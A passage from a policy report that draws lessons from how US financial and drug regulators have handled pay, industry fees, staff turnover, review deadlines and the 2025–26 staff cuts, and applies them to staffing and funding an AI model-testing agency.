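Even very good automation has a limited effect on staffing if the rest of the job stays the same. If reading transcripts takes half of a team's time and AI cuts that by 90%, the team needs 55% of its former hours per model and can test about 1.8 times as many models. Even if AI did all the reading, the team could only double its output, because staff would still have to decide which dangers to test for, compare models with human experts, investigate strange results and negotiate with the company over what to fix.

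AI will probably take over more of those tasks, and a small agency with good software may soon do work that required a much larger one in 2024. But models produce longer transcripts and work on harder problems, so there is more to check. An agency can accept some errors when it uses AI to sort ordinary results, but it needs a person who can defend the conclusion when it tells a minister that a model is safe enough to release or tells a court that a company broke the law.

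## What financial regulators show about pay and expertise

Financial regulators have competed with a rich industry for staff much longer than AI agencies have. In the United States, Congress let several of them set their own salaries, and most of those get their funding from the firms they oversee. If money were the main obstacle to good oversight, these agencies should have had enough experts to do their work.

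### Leaving the General Schedule

Hundreds of American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mostly for mortgages, failed in the 1980s. Congress overhauled bank supervision in 1989 and freed the bank regulators from the General Schedule. The pay rules covered six agencies, according to GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007), including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The six had to tell each other and Congress what they paid, and seek to keep their pay comparable so that they didn't compete for the same people. The OCC and one other agency started their new pay programs in January 1991, according to GAO's *Pay and Benefits* (1991).

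Few people moved between the regulators after the reform. From 1990 to 2006, 15,627 employees resigned or moved to another agency, and 86% of them left the federal government altogether. GAO's figures start in 1990, so they can't show whether agencies poached more from each other before the reform. The regulators still kept losing people to other employers. In 1997, 1,362 of about 15,400 employees, or nearly 9%, moved or resigned.

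### The SEC before and after its raise

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock markets and what companies tell investors, stayed on the General Schedule until 2002. *Pay Parity Implementation*, the SEC's plan for a new pay scale, reported that a second-year lawyer there could earn at most $72,000. The FDIC paid similar lawyers up to $97,800, or 36% more. Over four years the SEC had lost more than 1,300 people, over 40% of its staff, and more law students declined its job offers than accepted them.

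A law signed in January 2002 let the SEC raise salaries to match those of federal bank examiners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity*. The table compares turnover before the law with later figures from the SEC's inspector general, as reported in The Block's *Government report* (2022).

| Fiscal year | SEC, all staff | SEC lawyers | Whole government, all staff |
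|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 9.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |
| 1998 | 12.5% | 15.2% | 7.1% |
| 2000 | 13.8% | 17.5% | 6.8% |
| 2001 | 8.5% | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| 2020 | 3.8% | no figure | no figure |
| 2022 (to September 20) | 6.4% | 8.4% | no figure |

Turnover at the SEC fell from 13.8% in 2000 to 3.8% in 2020, but more than half of that fall came in 2001, before the new pay scale existed. The SEC had started paying a special supplement to lawyers, accountants and examiners that March, which probably helped. The technology boom had also just ended, and private firms were hiring fewer people. In 2020 the pandemic discouraged people from changing jobs. So higher pay very likely reduced turnover, but by much less than the full 10 percentage points.

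Allowances like those the British institute pays can lose their value, as an earlier supplement at the SEC did. In 1992 the SEC began paying experienced lawyers and accountants about 10% extra. Turnover fell for a while, but staff on the special rates could not receive the annual local raises that other federal employees got from 1994, so the advantage disappeared.

The SEC's new pay scale closed most of the gap with other regulators, but not with Wall Street. The SEC deliberately set it toward the lower end of what bank regulators paid. In 2004, staff were happier with their pay and jobs than three years earlier, according to a GAO survey reported in Government Executive's *Job satisfaction increasing at financial regulatory agency*.

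Keeping people longer is worth more than the turnover rate suggests, because new staff take a long time to learn the work. The SEC estimated that a recruit was at most 50% productive by the end of the first year and 80% by the end of the second. If productivity starts at zero and rises steadily between those points, a recruit does 0.25 years' worth of work in the first year and 0.65 in the second. Someone who leaves after two years has therefore done

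0.25 + 0.65 = 0.9

years of full work, or 45% of the time the agency paid for. If the recruit becomes fully productive by the end of the third year and stays for a fourth, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.8 years, or 70%. AI testers who arrive from a company or a university laboratory may learn faster, but these figures make the British institute's two-year terms look expensive.

The SEC failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud, the largest of its kind, even after raising staff pay. In 2009 the agency's inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff's investment business since 1992. The SEC had opened investigations and sent examiners both before and after the raise, but many of the staff were inexperienced, and they never checked with an independent party whether Madoff's trades had taken place.

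### Payments from the regulated firms

Banks pay the OCC an assessment based mainly on their size. The FDIC covers its costs from banks' insurance premiums and from its own investments. In Britain, firms pay annual fees to the Financial Conduct Authority and to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. The British regulators pass most of the money from fines to the Treasury, so they have little financial reason to fine more firms. Unlike these assessments and annual fees, user fees in drug regulation pay for the review of particular products.

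A levy gives an agency secure funding only if the agency is free to spend the money. The SEC collects fees from the securities industry, but Congress decides each year how much of that money the SEC can use. For the 2003 fiscal year, the SEC expected to collect $1.33 billion and asked for $76 million, or about $25,000 per employee, to pay for new salaries that Congress had just authorized. The administration left the $76 million out of its budget request but offered to let the SEC ask for about $25 million in leftover fees to begin paying them. The draft Great American AI Act would let the US testing center charge developers, but the center could face the same problem if the fees went through annual appropriations.

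Regulators can also become dependent on the firms that pay them. The Office of Thrift Supervision, one of the six agencies in the 1989 law, had special pay and was funded by fees. Washington Mutual paid the most, supplying 12% to 15% of the regulator's revenue. A Senate investigation found that the regulator had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008 without forcing it to correct them. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, and Congress later abolished the regulator.

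An AI levy would be even more concentrated. If six developers split the $84 million cost of IFP's equipped center equally, each would pay $14 million, or about 17% of the center's budget. An American bank could threaten to switch regulators, but AI developers could not do so under a single national law. Such a law would remove much of the danger, provided the companies could not withhold the money or negotiate the amount.

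### Where bank examiners go

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested the common suspicion that regulators go easy on firms they hope to join. They used a large collection of CVs from people who had worked for American bank regulators to track moves between regulators and private employers, then compared those moves with the number of enforcement actions in each state.

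Lucca and colleagues found that more people left regulation when enforcement was intense, although even more joined. If examiners were trading leniency for jobs at banks, more of them should leave when enforcement is light. The finding fits what the researchers call "regulatory schooling", in which officials learn how the rules work and banks pay more for that knowledge when regulators are strict. But this also gives officials a reason to keep the rules complicated, since their knowledge of complicated rules is valuable.

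The study also found that keeping staff had become harder. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88% of those who started in regulation in 1988 were still in it three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. If the same share left in each of the three years, the annual loss rose from about 4% to 14%. Special pay began between those two dates and evidently did not prevent the decline, although losses might have been worse without it. The most educated people tended to leave soonest. CVs are imperfect evidence, because people who want a new job are more likely to post one.

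Later work on securities lawyers points the same way. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting. Overall, the results were consistent with lawyers pursuing cases hard to show off their skill, though parts of the sample showed some evidence of leniency. Neither study rules out favors in individual cases, but they suggest that the EU AI Office should expect companies to be more eager to hire its staff now that it can impose fines.

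*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) measured leniency by comparing state and federal examiners who take turns inspecting the same American banks, on a fixed schedule and under largely the same standards. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The study attributed the difference mainly to state regulators' concern for the local economy and partly to their smaller resources. It found no sign that the prospect of future jobs in banking explained the difference.

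### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which mostly served technology start-ups, failed on March 10, 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve supervised the bank. In the Fed's review (Federal Reserve Board, 2023), Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's own managers first. He also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to get the known ones fixed.

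Part of this fits the capacity view. Between 2016 and 2022, assets in the banking sector grew 37% while the Fed's supervision headcount fell 3%, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure* (2023). The assets per supervisor therefore rose by

1.37 / 0.97 − 1 = 41%.

This is a crude measure of workload, since a bank that doubles its lending doesn't need twice as many examiners. But if the work grew at all, supervisors had less time for each bank.

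Supervisors already knew about problems at Silicon Valley Bank, which is stronger evidence for the authority view. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners noticed weaknesses in its handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued a formal finding only in November 2022. They were still working on an enforcement agreement when the bank collapsed. Staff told the reviewers that between 2018 and 2021 they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, and that their superiors expected them to gather more evidence before acting.

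The Fed already had the legal power to order the bank to change, but its examiners lacked the backing to use that power quickly. More examiners might have found the interest-rate problem sooner, but they would have worked under the same expectations. Barr was judging policies from a predecessor's time, which may have affected how much weight he gave them. Still, the delays in the bank's file are hard to explain by the number of examiners alone.

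### Signature Bank

Regulators closed Signature Bank in New York two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The FDIC, which supervised Signature, blamed staffing for much of what went wrong in its supervision. From 2020 to 2023, an average of 40% of the large-bank examiner posts in its New York office were vacant or filled by temporary staff, according to the Senate Banking Committee. The FDIC advertised the job of leading the Signature team twice in late 2021 and early 2022 and found no qualified applicants, according to a passage from its report reproduced on bankregblog.

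The shortage slowed the FDIC's oversight of Signature Bank. Of the 36 letters the FDIC sent the bank about the results of targeted reviews, 24 went out at least 100 days after examiners had discussed the results with its managers, according to the House Financial Services Committee (2023). The letters should generally have taken 50 to 60 days. The FDIC concluded that the vacancies and gaps in the team's skills "slowed earlier identification and reporting" of the bank's weaknesses, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FDIC says Signature oversight hampered by lack of New York staff*.

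The Signature case therefore supports the view that capacity is the main limit, but it also suggests that special pay and levies are not enough to create that capacity, since the FDIC had both and was still short of staff. Its New York managers had warned headquarters about the shortage several times since 2020. The FDIC also concluded that it should have lowered its rating of the bank's management, which it could have done with the staff it had.

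FindKnowDo's *FDIC Finds Poor Management and Lack of Oversight Causes of Signature Bank* points out that the FDIC barely mentioned supervisory culture, which the Fed had stressed. The two agencies may have had different problems. But a regulator that blames a failure on a lack of staff also makes a case for a larger budget, so the FDIC's account needs some outside evidence to support it.

As of a December 2023 review, the FDIC had done 53 of 71 examinations of banks' outside service providers late, including 14 that were more than three years late. It was short of examiners and had assigned the ones it had to legally required bank examinations, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2025). The inspector general had also found that early-career examiners were leaving faster than experienced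 ones retired, and saw a particular risk in losing examiners with advanced computing skills. An AI agency with too few testers could likewise meet its legal deadlines but postpone work on newer dangers.

Research on many banks also suggests that supervisors' time is useful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with similar banks that get less attention from supervisors because their districts have bigger banks. The banks that got more attention had safer loans and did better in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less.

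### Examiners inside the bank

The OCC and the Fed assign permanent teams to the largest banks, and many OCC examiners have worked full time in the banks' offices. The teams read internal risk reports, meet managers and follow up on problems as they arise. They also learn how a complicated company works, which would be hard to do from annual visits.

Even a large resident team can miss something important. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers default. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld important information about the trades from the OCC, which had also been slow to follow up on warning signs.

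Examiners who spend years with the same managers may also come to see the bank as the managers do. David Beim, a finance professor whom the New York Fed asked to review its supervision after the 2008 crisis, found staff too deferential to banks and afraid to speak up. This can happen even when examiners don't want a job at the bank, because they depend on its staff for explanations, see that the staff mean well, and have to go back to the same office after writing a critical report.

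The usual remedy for capture is to rotate examiners. The OCC and the Fed require rotation every five years, but the FDIC doesn't, according to *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026). In 2024, GAO recommended that the FDIC rotate certain case managers, who have a say in whether to escalate a problem, and the recommendation was still open in June 2026 (GAO, *Priority Open Recommendations*, 2026). Rotation loses some of the knowledge that made a resident examiner useful. That loss would matter for governments thinking of placing evaluators inside AI companies, and they would also have only a handful of companies to rotate evaluators between.

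### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The FDIC hired more people after the 2023 bank failures but lost about 20% of its staff in 2025, going from over 6,300 employees to just over 5,000, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026). The division that oversees large, complex banks also lost over 20%. Another 797 employees could retire during 2026, and a new examiner needs three years of training.

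The FDIC's 2026 budget is $2.49 billion, 16.4% less than the year before. Reg Report's *DOGE cuts to FDIC workforce live on in ’26 operating budget* (2025) attributes the reduction to staff cuts that followed White House demands. The FDIC is funded by a levy rather than an annual appropriation, so a shortage of tax money did not cause the cuts. A levy can protect an agency from budget fights in Congress, but a president who wants a smaller agency can still cut its staff.

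Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve Board's Vice Chair for Supervision, planned to cut its supervision division from 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026, Banking Dive reported. In June, Comptroller Jonathan Gould told Congress that the OCC had removed fixed examination requirements and put workday limits on examinations, changes he presented as relief for community banks (Gould 2026, *Statement of Jonathan V. Gould*). In September, he announced limits on how many days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee (Sanneh 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*).

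The OCC and the FDIC also adopted final rules in August that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh (2026), *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Both supporters and critics can cite Silicon Valley Bank. Its examiners wrote many findings about governance but were late with one about interest rates, which supports a narrower focus. But officials who must meet a higher standard before criticizing a bank may wait too long again. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop these policies because of growing risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

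It is too early to tell what the cuts will do to banks. The FDIC says it can still complete every full examination the law requires, and it has fewer banks to supervise than before. It has also assigned fewer examiners to banks with $10 billion to $30 billion in assets, and it examines many smaller banks less often for compliance with consumer law.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

The more than 4,000 insured banks in the United States report their finances every quarter on standard forms, so an examiner can compare one bank's bad loans with those of hundreds of others. More than 500 banks have failed since 2008, so regulators have had many chances to learn which warning signs matter. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, no standard way to report a model's dangers, and no comparable record of failures.

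The FDIC can recruit graduates and train them for three years because banking changes slowly enough for the training to stay useful. Frontier AI changes too fast for that, so AI agencies have to hire more people who are already experts, and companies pay experts the most.

But an AI agency needs far fewer people than a bank regulator. With 184 employees and six large developers to watch, IFP's equipped center would have about 30 people per developer, and it could pay them well for a small fraction of the FDIC's budget. Suppose the US center gave 100 technical staff at the 2025 General Schedule ceiling the same 36% raise that would have brought the SEC's young lawyers level with the FDIC's. Their salaries would rise from $195,200 to about $265,500, at a total cost of

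100 × $70,300 = $7.03 million a year.

The median engineer at a leading AI company would still earn almost twice as much. The raise would probably do most to keep people who already want to work for the government but can't afford to stay, and it would do little to keep someone who has an offer from Anthropic and no reason besides the raise to refuse it.

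## What drug regulators show about fees and deadlines

Unlike a bank, which can keep lending when its examiners fall behind, a drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. When the regulator has too few staff, companies lose sales and patients wait longer. Drug regulation therefore shows what happens when a government requires approval before release but doesn't employ enough people to review the products.

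### The company proves, the agency checks

Drug companies, not the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), run and pay for the trials of new drugs. A company first tests its drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA a plan for human trials, which the agency has 30 days to block. The first human trials are small and are meant mainly to find dangerous side effects. In later trials, researchers compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually assigning patients to groups at random.

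The company then submits an application with the results, the data behind them and a description of how it makes the drug. FDA physicians, statisticians and chemists check whether the evidence supports the company's claims, and inspectors visit factories and some trial sites. Since 1962 the law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Reviewers often disagree about whether a drug meets that standard, but they don't have to invent a new one for each drug.

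This division of labor saves the agency a lot of work. If a trial was too small, the company has to run another one. The FDA can also turn away an incomplete application within 60 days, before it starts a full review. Of the applications filed in fiscal year 2024, the agency approved 76% of the priority ones and 68% of the standard ones in the first round of review, according to preliminary figures in its *Performance Report to Congress*.

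The FDA still needs a large expert staff, even though applicants pay for the evidence it reviews. Its drug center had 6,044 employees in October 2024, according to the agency's *Net Hiring Data*. That figure overstates what new drugs alone require, because the center's staff also handle generic drugs and watch for problems with medicines already on sale.

### The bargain of 1992

In the 1980s taxpayers paid for all drug reviews, and the reviews were slow. Half of the new drugs the FDA approved between 1980 and 1992 took more than 26.6 months. AIDS activists demonstrated outside the agency's headquarters in October 1988 because patients were dying while they waited for treatments. Only 2% to 3% of new drugs reached the American market first, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians.

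The delays also cost companies sales, about $83 million a month for a drug that would sell for $1 billion a year. The industry had resisted fees, partly because Congress might have used the money to replace the agency's regular budget. It accepted them in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which lets the FDA collect fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a minimum.

A company pays one fee when it applies, whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and further fees each year for products it already sells. The application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $2,374,200 in 2016. By the 2026 fiscal year it was almost $4.7 million for an application with clinical data.

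In exchange, the FDA promised to decide faster. It phased in the original targets while it hired staff. It was to decide on time for 55% of the applications it received in 1994, 70% in 1995, 80% in 1996 and 90% in 1997. Today it aims to decide on 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within ten. For drugs with a new active ingredient, those periods start only after the 60-day check, so the targets are about eight and twelve months from submission.

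Every five years, before Congress renews the fees, the FDA negotiates these targets with the industry and sets them out in a "commitment letter". The most recent letter also promised more than 200 new staff and new kinds of meeting with companies, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. The current law expires in September 2027.

The targets cover decisions, so the FDA can meet one by refusing a drug. No law requires it to meet them, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If it misses a date, the drug stays off the market. Stealth BioTherapeutics, which was developing a treatment for a rare genetic disease, had a decision date of January 29, 2025. The FDA moved it to April 29 and then missed that date, according to Gibson Dunn's *Missed PDUFA Targets*. It approved the drug in September.

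The fees paid for a large expansion in staff. GAO found in 2002 that the FDA had the equivalent of about 2,300 full-time employees available for drug reviews in 2001, up from about 1,300 in 1992. By 2000, fees covered almost half of the FDA's spending on drug reviews, according to the Cato Institute.

| Measure | Before the fees | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median review time | 26.6 months (1980–1992) | 12.9 months (1992–2012), then 9.9 months (2012–2022) |
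| Median time to approval | 29 months (1987) | 17 months (within two years of the act) |
| Average review time | 33 months (1991) | 19 months (2001) |

The top row comes from *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, the middle one from the review for emergency physicians and the bottom one from KFF Health News. The rows cover different sets of drugs, but all show a large fall.

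The FDA's legal power made this bargain possible. Companies agreed to pay for more reviewers because they couldn't sell their drugs without a decision from the agency. People who put legal power first could reasonably claim the FDA as their best case, because its power came decades before adequate staffing and then helped to fund it, though patients spent years waiting in between.

### Reviewers or fees

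Critics of the 1992 act suspected that the FDA had become faster because it now worked for the companies that paid it. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) tested this against a simpler explanation, that the agency had more people. They studied 843 applications for new drugs submitted between 1977 and 2000, before and after the fees began. Their sample included 320 drugs that the FDA had rejected. A study of approved drugs alone could have missed weak applications that the agency had left waiting.

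Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff, and the amount of money for staff mattered much more than where it came from. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) reported that the study also found no sign of faster approvals for larger companies. The headline is misleading because fees did affect approval times by paying for reviewers. On these results, an equal sum from taxpayers would have done about as well.

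The estimate of 3.3 months can't apply to every additional hundred people. With about 1,000 more staff, it would imply a reduction of

10 × 3.3 = 33 months,

which is longer than the median review before 1992. The first few hundred reviewers probably cleared most of the queue, and later ones made less difference. The deadlines also arrived at the same time as the money, so it is hard to say how much faster the new staff would have worked without them.

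Other research broadly supports the view that both the act and the workload mattered. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* looked at final approvals, because an agency could meet its deadlines by sending drugs back for another round of review. It concluded that the acts shortened approval times by more than the existing trend would have. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a literature review, cites work by Mary Olson showing that heavier workloads were still associated with longer reviews after the fees began.

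### What happens just before a deadline

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who led the 2003 study, later worked with Zucker and Avorn to compare the dates of FDA approvals with what happened to the drugs afterwards (*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, 2008). They found that once the act took effect, approvals bunched up in the last weeks before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times.

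| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs have this kind of problem. If 2% of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would imply about 10% for those approved just before a deadline, but the interval allows anything from 2.6% to 36%. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that there was a difference than of how large it was.

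Drugs approved near their deadlines may also be difficult cases that reviewers needed all the available time to judge, which could explain part of the result. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines as well as before, and difficult cases should be common among the late approvals too.

FDA officials, including the economist Clark Nardinelli, replied in the same journal that the study had misclassified some drugs and that they found no significant difference when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter and his coauthors reran their analysis with corrected data and still found more problems with drugs approved just before the deadlines. In 2012 Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall published a fuller analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, with the same general result. They also had evidence from the FDA's advisory committees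 that deadlines may cut short the discussion at the end of a review, when reviewers work out what to tell doctors about a drug's risks.

The case for waiting has limits in medicine because slow reviews also kill people. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2008) estimated that quicker access under the fee acts saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety. So the acts probably helped patients overall, even if the bunching effect is real. An agency could keep most of the gain and still give reviewers an easy way to extend the deadline for a difficult case.

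Another worry is that an agency grows too close to companies it negotiates with every five years. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* links the fee laws to a more cooperative relationship between the FDA and the industry. Aducanumab is an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021, although none of the agency's outside advisers had voted that the evidence was sufficient. Carpenter's 2003 results count against the idea that large companies buy faster reviews, but they don't show whether cooperation makes reviewers more lenient.

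### Hiring outside the federal pay scale

Fees didn't solve the FDA's hiring problems. Pink Sheet's *FDA Workforce Problems Include Long Hiring Cycle, Large Temporary Staff* describes a report by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service that found staff were overworked and underpaid, and hiring was slow enough to discourage good candidates. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act let the FDA hire scientists for its work on medical products outside the usual competitive procedures and pay them up to the president's salary of $400,000, about twice the General Schedule's ceiling.

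Robert Califf, who ran the FDA twice, could compare the two hiring systems because the food and tobacco staff stayed under the old rules until near the end of his second term. In *Fixing Humpty Dumpty*, Califf (2026) recalls that managers there often waited a long time for a list of candidates who lacked the main qualifications, while good people gave up and took private jobs. Under the Cures Act powers, he writes, the agency could hire in a reasonable time and, "most of the time, compete successfully with the private sector".

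This is a former commissioner's recollection, without hiring times or acceptance rates. The comparison is still useful because both groups worked for the same agency in the same years. But drug companies offer a typical statistician far less than Anthropic's average pay, so the same powers would help the US testing center less.

Even with these powers, some jobs stayed hard to fill. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) reported that vacancies among the investigators who inspect drug factories rose from 9% in November 2021 to 16% in June 2024. The FDA carried out 36% fewer of these inspections in 2023 than in 2019. Investigators travel for weeks at a time, often abroad, and good pay is only part of what would persuade them to stay.

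### The cuts of 2025

The FDA's drug center then lost almost a fifth of its staff, going from 6,044 people at the start of October 2024 to 4,888 at the end of December 2025.

| Drug center, fiscal year | Joined | Left | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 658 | 355 | +303 |
| 2024 | 546 | 287 | +259 |
| 2025 | 126 | 1,219 | −1,093 |

Departures explain about two-thirds of the swing between 2024 and 2025. The rest came from the near halt in hiring, which would have shrunk the center even with normal turnover. User fees protected the center's staffing no better than the levy on banks had protected the FDIC's.

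FDA reviews stayed surprisingly close to schedule at first. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* summarizes an Endpoints News analysis of 53 new drugs and biologics approved that year. Only two took longer than 12 months after the FDA accepted the application, and in both cases the agency had extended the review to look at new data. Silverman and Pham (2026) likewise found in *It's About Time* that the FDA met nearly all of its targets for novel products.

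One reason may be which staff left. Commissioner Marty Makary said the layoffs spared scientists and reviewers and fell on administrative and support staff, according to FDA Law Blog's *Reports Document FDA Review Delays* (2025). His claim doesn't cover the many other people who retired or resigned. A review also takes most of a year, so much of the work on drugs approved in 2025 was done before the largest staff losses, which came between July and September.

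The FDA showed signs of strain in the second half of 2025. It missed 11% of its decision dates in the third quarter, compared with an average of 4%, according to RBC Capital Markets analysts cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. The FDA Group reports another RBC figure, that only 78% of approvals in the second half were on time, down from a historical range of 85–90%. This drop is probably less alarming than it sounds. The figure very likely counts refusals as well as delays, since the historical range includes the 87% of applications that RBC said the FDA normally approved.

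Some delays also don't show up in the official numbers. When a company sends in substantial new data during a review, the FDA may call it a "major amendment" and add three months. A standard ten-month review can therefore take 13 months and still count as on time. Fierce Biotech's *Praxis faces FDA decision delay as analysts point finger at agency layoffs* describes several such extensions, which continued into 2026. In another case, the drug company KalVista said the FDA had blamed a late decision on "heavy workload and limited resources". Some of the amendments surely justified the extra time, but outsiders can't easily tell which.

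The number of drugs the FDA approves is a poor guide to how well staffed it is, because the total depends heavily on how many good drugs companies submit. The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, against about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*. But it approved only 37 in 2022, when it had more staff than in 2025.

By late 2026, the damage was clearest in work without a prominent deadline. *Federal Service* (Califf, 2026) says that the FDA was mostly meeting its fee targets, but that companies had lost access to advice from experienced staff and that inspections and the monitoring of drugs already on sale were depleted. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that manufacturers were behind schedule on hundreds of follow-up studies that the agency had required. Some were years late, so the 2025 cuts can't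 be the only cause.

The FDA was already struggling to hold meetings with companies on time before the cuts. It aims to hold 90% of one common type within 60 days of a request. It did so for 80% of those requested in the 2024 fiscal year and 83% so far of those requested in 2025. Short-staffed managers will naturally protect the targets that Congress and investors watch most closely. The FDIC similarly neglected banks' service providers when it ran short of examiners.

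The agency has been trying to rebuild. In July 2026, Beasley reported for Reuters, in *Biotech experts want FDA drug reviews based on science, not politics*, that it had lost more than 3,000 people in all and planned to fill 2,200 posts. Its main drug-review division had also had six leaders in 18 months. In November more than 1,000 jobs were still open and companies were finding the agency harder to deal with, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported the same day that the FDA had quietly shelved a program for much faster reviews, which Makary had started before resigning in May.

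### Britain's queue for medicines

Britain's prior approval system for medicines has had worse trouble. After Brexit, its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), lost its EU work and the fees that came with it. It reorganized and cut staff while taking on sole responsibility for decisions it had shared with other European regulators. From 2022, applications to start clinical trials and to sell generic drugs waited well beyond their legal time limits.

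A queue like this is harder to clear than to prevent. Suppose that an agency receives 100 applications a month and loses a fifth of its capacity, so that it can decide only 80. After a year, 240 applications are waiting. To clear them in another year while 100 new ones arrive each month, it has to decide

100 + 240/12 = 120 a month,

which is 50% more than it can manage. Hiring back the people it lost would only stop the queue from growing.

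The government gave the MHRA an extra £10 million in 2023, and by September the agency was again assessing new trial applications within the legal time limit. The queue for generic drugs lasted into 2024. The agency also reduced the work per application. In October 2023 it introduced a 14-day route for the lowest-risk trials, and since January 2024 it has offered a shorter procedure for medicines that a trusted foreign regulator, such as the FDA, has already approved.

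The queue did not lead anyone to sell unapproved medicines, so the safeguard held. But researchers had to postpone trials and the health service waited for cheaper drugs. James O'Shaughnessy's 2023 review for the government found that Britain had dropped from fourth to tenth place in the world for late-stage commercial trials. Most of that drop came before the queue was at its worst, though the queue probably added to it.

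### How much of this applies to AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a prior approval system for frontier AI and lists the preparations a government should make before using one. Carpenter is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that the product an AI regulator would approve is hard to define, and that its possible harms are much less well understood than a drug's.

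Drug and AI regulation differ most in the evidence available. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below one in 1,000. Trial patients resemble later patients closely enough for that result to be informative. No comparable trial exists to test whether a model would help with a biological attack or evade its developer's control. METR thought that Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk. An AI agency could require companies to pay for evidence, as the FDA does, but its staff would have to work out what counts as good evidence while they were judging it. That takes more expertise per product than checking a trial against an established standard.

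Developers also change models after release, by retraining them, adjusting their safeguards or connecting them to new tools. The FDA has a similar problem, because companies keep changing how they make approved drugs. In the 2025 fiscal year it received 75 applications for new active ingredients and biologics, and 3,454 requests about manufacturing changes, or about 46 for each application. Slightly more than half of those requests were for changes that didn't require prior approval. An AI agency that required approval for every update could easily spend most of its time on trivial ones.

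The FDA can approve a plan for future changes to a medical device that uses AI, so that the maker doesn't have to seek approval for each one. This works best when the device has one job, such as finding tumors on a scan, and the maker can specify how to retest it. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and its developer may not know what an update will change.

Ten months is also too long for reviewing an AI model. A company may spend a decade developing a drug and sell it for another decade or more, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic replace their models within months. Deadlines for AI reviews would have to be much shorter, and the evidence on deadlines suggests that rushed reviewers would make more mistakes.

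Fees look easy by comparison. The nine notable models released between April and September 2026 imply about 18 a year. Dividing the $84 million cost of IFP's equipped center among them gives

$84 million / 18 = $4.7 million per model,

almost exactly the price of a drug application. Two of the nine were Chinese open-weight models whose developers might never pay, and without those the fee would be $6 million. Either sum is small for a frontier company. But drug companies pay because a slow FDA keeps their products off the market, and an AI developer can release its model whether or not the US testing center has finished.

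## Which oversight designs still work when the agency is slow

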